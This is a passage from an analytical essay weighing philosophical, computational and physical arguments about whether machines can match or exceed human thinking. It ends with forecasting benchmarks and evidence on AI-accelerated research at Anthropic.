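Bishop's argument about understanding comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. The instructions tell him which symbols to write in response, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer following the same instructions as a program would only be doing what Searle did by hand, so he concludes that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

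The most common objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one component of the room, like the processor in a computer, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system of man, instructions and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would have two systems in one head, and that the English-speaking one would be unaware of what the other understood.

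This is hard to settle by intuition, because nobody has experienced anything like the room. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce a word. If Searle did one a second without sleeping, he would take more than 3,000 years to write each word. We may be right that a man shuffling symbols understands nothing, but we formed that intuition by picturing a much smaller task.

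The dispute makes little difference to whether machines can out-think people. Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, so if the questions were about number theory, it would produce correct proofs. His argument is therefore compatible with a machine that outperforms people at all intellectual work and understands none of it. If Searle is right and thinking is defined to require understanding, humans would always out-think computers, but that would not be a reason to expect humans to make better decisions, discover more or win a conflict.

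### Dancing with pixies

In his own argument about consciousness, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, Bishop tries to show that if a computer could be conscious, almost everything would be.

Suppose a robot sees a red apple and has a conscious experience of red simply because its program is running. Over the few seconds it looks at the apple, its input is fixed, so the program passes through one particular series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a series of physical states as it cools. We can label the tea's first state as the program's first state, its second as the program's second, and so on. Under this labelling, the tea has gone through the same computation as the robot. If the computation alone produced an experience of red, the tea must have had one too, and so must every other object that changes without repeating itself. Bishop finds this absurd and so rejects the idea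 that computation can produce consciousness.

Critics including the philosopher David Chalmers reply that the tea does not run the program. If the apple had been green, the robot's program would have entered different states, whereas the tea would have cooled in exactly the same way. Bishop chose a single run with fixed input to avoid this problem. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether a robot's experience now can depend on what its program would have done in circumstances that never arose. Bishop thinks it cannot, while his critics think that responding differently to different inputs is part of what it means to run a program.

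Whoever is right, a machine may not need conscious experience to be capable. Chess programs presumably feel nothing when they beat grandmasters. Bishop argues, however, that a robot without understanding, consciousness or insight could not form its own goals, so it would have no reason to subjugate people unless an engineer programmed it to.

But machines can cause trouble with goals that people gave them, even if they have no desires of their own. Bishop's own example is a pair of pricing programs that two Amazon sellers used in April 2011. The programs reacted to each other's prices until *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, cost $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping, a price that no engineer wanted.

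### Skill without rules

Other arguments are about performance, so they would set a real limit if they were correct. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one of the earliest in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Researchers at the time tried to make programs intelligent by writing down experts' knowledge as explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that experts don't work by following such rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about how much distance to keep, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and knows without consulting anything when the rule doesn't apply. A programmer who tries to capture this by adding rules about when to apply the first rule will then need more rules for applying those.

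Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules. Engineers got around the problem by training networks instead. To make a network that recognises cats, they show it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers are usually correct. Nobody has to know how to define a cat. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding, and the skill is in the adjusted numbers. Even if Dreyfus showed that no one can write down a skill as rules about cats or traffic, he did not show that no computer can have the skill.

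In a later edition of the book, Dreyfus accepted that such networks avoided his original objection, but argued that a network would not generalise from its examples as people do unless it had something like our bodies and needs. Some evidence supports this. Bishop describes work in which Szegedy and colleagues made a network misclassify pictures by changing them too slightly for people to notice. The same changes could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. The networks had evidently learned to rely on features that people ignore.

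This is good evidence that networks can see differently from people, and in this case worse. It doesn't show a general limit, because an unfamiliar way of generalising can also be an advantage, as it was with the "alien" moves that startled Go players.

Bishop also borrows what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but no amount of climbing will get it there. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that every advance in AI leads to human-level AI, but it is incomplete as an argument for a limit. We know the monkey will fail because we know the height of trees and the distance to the moon, and nobody has comparable measurements for machine learning and the human mind.

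### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that human-level AI is impossible for a mathematical reason. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first appeared in 2022, and the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

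Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. Simon (2023), in a review of their book, lists features of such systems. They draw on a steady supply of energy, so they do not generally settle into equilibrium. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing. They are also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Landgrebe and Smith add that a complex system's behaviour depends on its longer history as well as on the last step or two, and that averages over time and space lose essential information about it. They conclude that no statistical model can fit the data well enough to predict what the system will do.

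Chaos is the easiest of these features to examine. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. On average, an error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth can ruin the prediction after about 20 steps. A computer can easily run this rule, but it cannot follow a particular chaotic physical system for long when nobody can measure the starting point exactly. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Oslo two months from now, but it can produce realistic weather for as long as it runs.

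Similarly, to equal a capable person, an AI has to behave as sensibly as some capable person might, but it does not have to predict what one particular brain will do next. This shows that a process can be unpredictable and still run on a computer. It does not refute the whole argument, because chaos is only one of the features on the list.

Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes between simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulating it, which means copying the internal process as well. Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, which most AI researchers are not trying to do. Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving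 cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof would make them, while Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

He also points out a gap in the logic. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To conclude "impossible" from this, they would have to show that nobody could ever invent another type. Smith came close to acknowledging this in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would require a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. This is a prediction about mathematics, and it allows that the barriers could be overcome.

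Simon notes that most complex systems, including three bodies moving under each other's gravity, can't be solved exactly, so scientists use approximations instead. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no approximation of this kind of system could ever be good enough for human-level AI. That is a much stronger claim than that some systems are harder to approximate than others, which everyone accepts.

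Landgrebe and Smith themselves chose language as a test of that claim. They call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and argue that machines cannot achieve it because there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training material. Language models trained on samples of text now hold long conversations, translate, and explain mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this is not real mastery, but then they need to describe something that a person with mastery can do and a language model cannot, and show that the obstacle is permanent.

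### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most precise argument of this type in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it. But they claim that nobody could find the right program by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

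Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. A method that must try every string of *n* zeros and ones needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. When *n* is 300, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, with no errors in the data, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves at least slightly like a person. For each situation *s*, a set *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the human-like behaviours among all possible behaviours *B*. With a probability that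 is not negligible, she must find a program for which

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

If 2 of 8 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program must beat that by a small margin, ε, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but only slowly. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

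They then use a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.

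The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable too is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as the human behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test the resulting programs on new data, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
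5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So no fast learning method can solve AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but will behave differently from people in a huge number of situations.

### What the proof leaves out

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds the mistake in step 2 (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). He notes that the method in step 1 only had to learn from examples of human behaviour, but in step 2 it has to learn from any data that a computer can efficiently generate. A method that does the first task very well could still be useless for the second.

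The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from arbitrary data, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. For example, no feasible method is likely to learn a good cryptographic code from its outputs. To show that human-like AI is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that human behaviour is one of these unlearnable patterns.

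Guerzhoy demonstrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Every step works as before, and the conclusion would be that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so since 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

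Computers can learn these things because the data have structure and the learning method suits that structure. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design particularly suited to natural images. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters. Nobody has described this structure precisely enough to prove whether it makes learning easy or hard.

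A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human thinking is general enough to include unlearnable patterns, because people can follow almost any set of instructions, including those for encrypting a message. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that if the written steps are part of the data, the pattern may become much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted message, but neither could another person, so an AI does not need to do that to reach human level.

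Children are also evidence against a very general version of the claim. They learn to speak and behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited number of examples. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task, so they show that a learner with the right starting point can succeed, not that learning from nothing is feasible. The proof does not rule out engineers finding such a starting point.

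Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that human-like AI can be achieved by learning. Even if the theorem's proof were successfully repaired, it would apply only to behaving like a person, and a machine can out-think people without resembling them. For example, a system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove is not human-like in that respect.

### The argument that it is possible

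The best-known argument for the other side comes from Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). One version of it is short.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it.

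Bishop (2020) rejects this way of thinking and traces its appeal to the idea that if computers can adequately model the brain, it should be possible to program them to act like minds.

Line 1 means that the brain works entirely by physical processes, which its parts and their arrangement determine. Anyone who believes that thinking requires a non-physical soul will reject it. But neuroscientists have so far found no step in brain activity that needs a non-physical cause, and injuries, drugs and electrical stimulation all alter thinking in ways that fit the physical view.

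Line 2 is the most doubtful. A computer can emulate the brain only if it can calculate the relevant physical processes closely enough. The known laws of physics seem to permit this, but nobody has proved that every process in nature is computable, and Penrose thinks the brain contains an exception. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. If it had to include individual molecules, emulation could be possible in principle but require a far more powerful computer than people could afford to build.

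But engineers may not need to copy a brain. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and today's AI systems do a lot of intellectual work with a design that only loosely resembles nerve cells. Rapaport adds that people vary, so there is no single "human level", and a machine only has to get within the human range. If another design can match what the brain does, human-level AI would be possible even if line 2 is false.

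Searle would object to line 3. He liked to point out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated brain might not really think. But the comparison depends on what we want from the simulation. A computer model of rain doesn't contain any rain, but a proof or a chess move is information, so a simulated mathematician's proof is just as much a proof as a real one's. Chalmers's conclusion requires only that the emulation can do what the brain does, and leaves open whether it would also be conscious.

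Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, engineers who understand something about intelligence should be able to produce it too. Guerzhoy makes a similar argument in the 2026 paper. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. Suppose that, under the usual assumption that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, producing such creatures is intractable. Then either the assumption is false or something extraordinarily improbable happened on Earth.

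Guerzhoy takes this as a reason to doubt the intractability, but he also mentions an objection. Anyone who wonders about the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence does not show that intelligence was likely to evolve. Evolution also had billions of years and an entire planet to work with, and a mathematically tractable process can still take far longer than any engineering project.

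The evolutionary argument is therefore weak evidence about how hard human-level AI is to build. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that no physical system could ever think as well as a person, because people are physical systems. Proving a permanent limit would require identifying something that brains have and no artificial device could have, and then showing that intellectual work depends on it. But even a perfect copy of a brain would only think as well as the original, so Chalmers needed a separate argument to show that machines could think better than people.

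## How far beyond human ability could machine thinking go?

Known physics would allow machines to think far faster than people and on a much larger scale. The benefit would depend on the task. A faster thinker has a great advantage at proving theorems, a small one at predicting next month's weather, and none at noughts and crosses, where two competent adults draw every game. It is also uncertain whether machines could improve themselves quickly enough to approach the physical limits.

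### Neurons and chips

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and a modern AI chip's clock runs at nearly two billion cycles a second.

A transistor is also smaller than a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, although a synapse does a more complicated job. Computers don't have to fit inside a skull, so they can be as large as a warehouse or larger. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine spread over a small country could exchange signals between its farthest parts as quickly as a brain does.

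These ratios do not mean that a computer thinks a million times faster than a person. A chip may need many steps to do what a neuron does in one, and it spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using about 100 billion neurons at once.

The brain also uses little power, about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a machine running on 20 watts could erase up to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An operation that combines two 16-bit numbers into one erases about 16 bits, so this limit would allow roughly 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> such operations a second.

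Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations a second on 700 watts. Each one takes some 15 million times more energy than Landauer's minimum. Engineers are unlikely to close the whole gap, because fast and reliable switching takes extra energy. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that kept enough information to run its steps backwards could in principle use even less. Machines can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts.

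### Krauss's trillionfold gap

The physical obstacle looks much larger in Krauss's 2015 estimate. He calculated that a computer equivalent to the brain would need 10 terawatts, which was within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. That is a trillion times the 10 watts he assumed the brain uses, so he expected the gap to take 120 years to close.

Krauss did not show where his figure of 10 terawatts came from. A good graphics chip in 2015 did about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second per watt. At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would have powered more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second.

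Later work suggests far fewer operations would be enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on counting the signals in the brain. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second. If modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

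The table shows what each assumption would mean for a machine built from H100 chips, with electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour and efficiency doubling every three years, as Krauss assumed.

| Operations per second needed | Power | Electricity per hour | Doublings to reach 20 watts | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Carlsmith's best guess) | 700 watts | $0.11 | 5 | 15 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (Carlsmith's high figure) | 700 megawatts | $105,000 | 25 | 75 |
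| 10<sup>23</sup> (implied by Krauss) | 70 gigawatts | $10.5 million | 32 | 95 |

Almost all of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how much computation it takes to match a brain. Estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> differ by a factor of a hundred million, whereas the H100 chip does perhaps 60 times as many operations per watt as the chips of 2015, partly because it uses lower-precision numbers.

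Krauss's implied figure also conflicts with Landauer's limit. A brain that did 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second on 10 watts would have 10<sup>−22</sup> joules for each, which is too little to erase one bit, so the brain cannot be doing that many ordinary operations. A computer might still need that many to imitate it in detail. In 2013 researchers used Japan's K computer, which drew about 12 megawatts, to simulate a network about 1% of the size of the brain's, and one second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. At that rate, simulating a whole brain in real time would take about 3 terawatts, which is not far from Krauss's number. But an engineer who only wants a machine to do what a brain can do doesn't need to copy the brain in that much detail.

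Carlsmith's own estimate is uncertain too. As a check, he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, as Moravec had done, and got results from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on which model of the retina he used. He also stresses that hardware is only part of the problem. Someone has to create the right software, and training a system means running it many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. The table therefore shows only what it might take to run a finished program, not when one will exist.

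If Carlsmith's best guess is roughly right, energy use does not keep machines below the human level. A machine would use 35 times more power than a brain, but few employers would care because that power would cost 11 cents an hour.

### Faster, more numerous or better

More computation does not automatically produce better thinking. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a machine could be far ahead of people.

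A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. The benefit is smaller when the work includes waiting. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and trials with patients take eight of them, even infinitely fast thinking saves only two years, unless it finds a way to shorten the trials.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as many as one person working full time would in 440 years. A company can now direct that much effort at one question in a few days, although an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. Adding more minds helps most when the work divides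 into parts, and much less when each step depends on the one before, as in writing a novel.

Bostrom uses "quality superintelligence" to mean a mind that is at least as fast as a human's and vastly smarter. He compares the gap between such a mind and ours to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster would presumably not discover calculus, and neither would a million chimpanzees. Perhaps some ideas are as far beyond people as calculus is beyond a chimpanzee.

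### Are people already universal explainers?

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, rejects that last possibility. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. According to the summary of his position in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an AI that could create explanations would be the same kind of thinker as a person.

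Deutsch bases his argument on a comparison with computers. A pocket calculator may only be able to add, but any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. With enough memory, a phone could eventually compute anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Deutsch believes that there is a similar threshold for explaining, and that humans have crossed it while chimpanzees have not. In his view, minds above the threshold differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with notebooks and computers.

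More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and some people at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Deutsch whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch generally attributes such differences between people to what they have learned and what interests them, rather than to the brain's hardware. That could be true of many people, but it is hard to test because nobody can change an adult's childhood.

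Another objection is that carrying out a calculation is not the same as understanding it. One contributor to the online discussion of Deutsch's view points out that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could in principle perform any computation, with no idea what the steps were for. Deutsch needs it to be true that everyone can grasp any explanation, but the mathematics of computers supports only the claim that anyone with enough paper can follow any program.

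Even if Deutsch is right, the differences in speed and memory between humans and machines could be enormous in practice. Someone who read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would finish in 16 years, and would still have to remember the early parts by then. A machine limited only in Deutsch's sense could still be a superintelligence.

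### Problems that limit every thinker

Some limits, such as computational hardness, come from the problem itself and apply equally to brains and machines. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised computational hardness as an objection to "runaway intelligence" in an article for Live Science. According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, he also appealed to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

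Littman's point is about problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. Their solutions are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them in a reasonable time. One example is deciding whether a delivery driver can visit every address on a list within a given distance. If the only way to solve such a problem is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. A machine a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

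The apparent hardness of some computing problems is a good reason to doubt that raw speed solves everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines could go far beyond people. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Even if they are, the hardness would apply to the worst cases, and real problems usually have structure that a clever method can use. In 2006, researchers found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, which they could not have done by trying every route. A good approximation is also enough for most purposes, and people face the same hard problems with much slower hardware.

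Another limit is chaos, which rules out detailed weather forecasts months ahead. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by only ten doublings, or 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster. Even a superintelligence could not get past this limit without better measurements. But forecasters had not yet reached it in 2023, when Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures in a comparison by GraphCast's developers.

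Sometimes the necessary information does not exist. The surviving inscriptions in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, contain only a few thousand signs. That may be too few for any reader, however intelligent, to work out what the words mean.

These limits prevent machines from overtaking people only at tasks where people already perform close to the limit. People have reached the limit at noughts and crosses, but evidently had not reached it in mathematics. For many practical skills, nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

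### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, who questioned whether anyone had tested Moravec's paradox, say they believe people already perform close to the limit at many important tasks. They accept that machines are far ahead at chess, where fast calculation matters, but expect few real-world tasks to be like that. In other tasks, they argue, much of the error is "irreducible" because the events involved are partly random.

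"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

To illustrate irreducible error, suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if not, for an average of 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, so a perfect forecaster would barely beat a decent one. But the limit can move, because a machine that found relevant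 information people had missed might have good reason to say 90%.

The best test so far is ForecastBench, whose questions are all about future events, so no model can have learned the answers. It compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In an early comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The institute, which runs the test, projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

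AI systems seem to have matched the superforecasters slightly sooner than that. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

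ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics, where past records help a great deal. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often require judgement about a one-off event. In spring 2026, superforecasters still led on the market questions, scoring 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

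Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so improving machines are being compared with an old human score. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the different questions, and agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is sound. The objection is particularly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows people to use tools that have improved since 2024.

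The market questions have another weakness. Forecasters receive the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders, and they can do quite well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with the price they had received. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price. None reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the few who would succeed by luck among so many. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Perhaps the price is near the limit of what anyone can know, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or perhaps the test has too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

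Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, since AI roughly matches people but does not meaningfully outperform them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. "Already false" goes too far for forecasting, but the trend is against their prediction. AI went from clearly worse than people to about equal within a few years, and nothing in the results shows that it has stopped improving.

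Evidence on persuasion is thinner, mainly because researchers cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe tests in which people reported whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. A 2025 experiment led by Philipp Schoenegger came somewhat closer to testing harmful persuasion. Participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success, but the model was more persuasive, even when arguing for a wrong answer that would cost the participant money. However, the stakes were small, the participants did not know that the answer was wrong, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

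Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated forecasts or limited patience. Patience may matter a great deal in persuasion. A program that is only as convincing as a good salesperson, but can talk to a million people at once and never gets tired, would be far more influential than any salesperson.

### Machines that improve machines

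Even if machines could in principle think far better than humans, someone or something has to build them. I. J. Good expected machines to do this themselves, each designing a better one, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would get faster. In a simple model, each doubling of a machine's ability makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 0.75 years, the third about 0.56, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the machine's ability would be infinite if physical limits did not stop it first. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, progress slows down, with doublings taking 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on. Even then, five doublings,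 a 32-fold improvement, would take only about 13 years.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to expect the slower kind of progress. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. A chess program, for example, needs several times more computing power for each equal gain in playing strength. He adds that growth tends to run into bottlenecks, because the slowest part of a process holds back the rest.

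Bloom's number is less discouraging than it sounds, because an 18-fold rise in effort over about 20 doublings is roughly 15% more work per doubling. If each doubling had made researchers more than 15% faster, the doublings could have sped up without any extra people. Better chips evidently did not help chip designers that much. An AI that does research contributes more directly than a faster chip, so the returns could be larger this time, but past data on chips cannot show whether they are. Thorstad has a good case against treating an intelligence explosion as the default, but he has not shown that one is impossible.

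### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

The first detailed outside evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's unreleased models, training data and staff surveys. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

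METR relied partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without that use of AI.

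Other measures of AI's contribution vary widely. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code is as good and concise as before, the eightfold increase still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

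METR's result seriously challenges the view that AI cannot yet speed up its own development, but it is not evidence that machines are improving themselves without people. The report says that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that AI might do so soon.

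Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

The index could exaggerate the speed-up because it measures tasks that are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to argue that gains on messy real work are much slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the argument does not contradict METR's finding, but it is a reason not to extend that finding to every kind of thinking.

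Progress can also speed up without starting an explosion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier speedup in April 2024, when the best models' scores began rising nearly twice as fast. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One good idea can raise the pace once without making it keep rising. Good's argument requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, and a single doubling of the pace cannot show whether that is happening.

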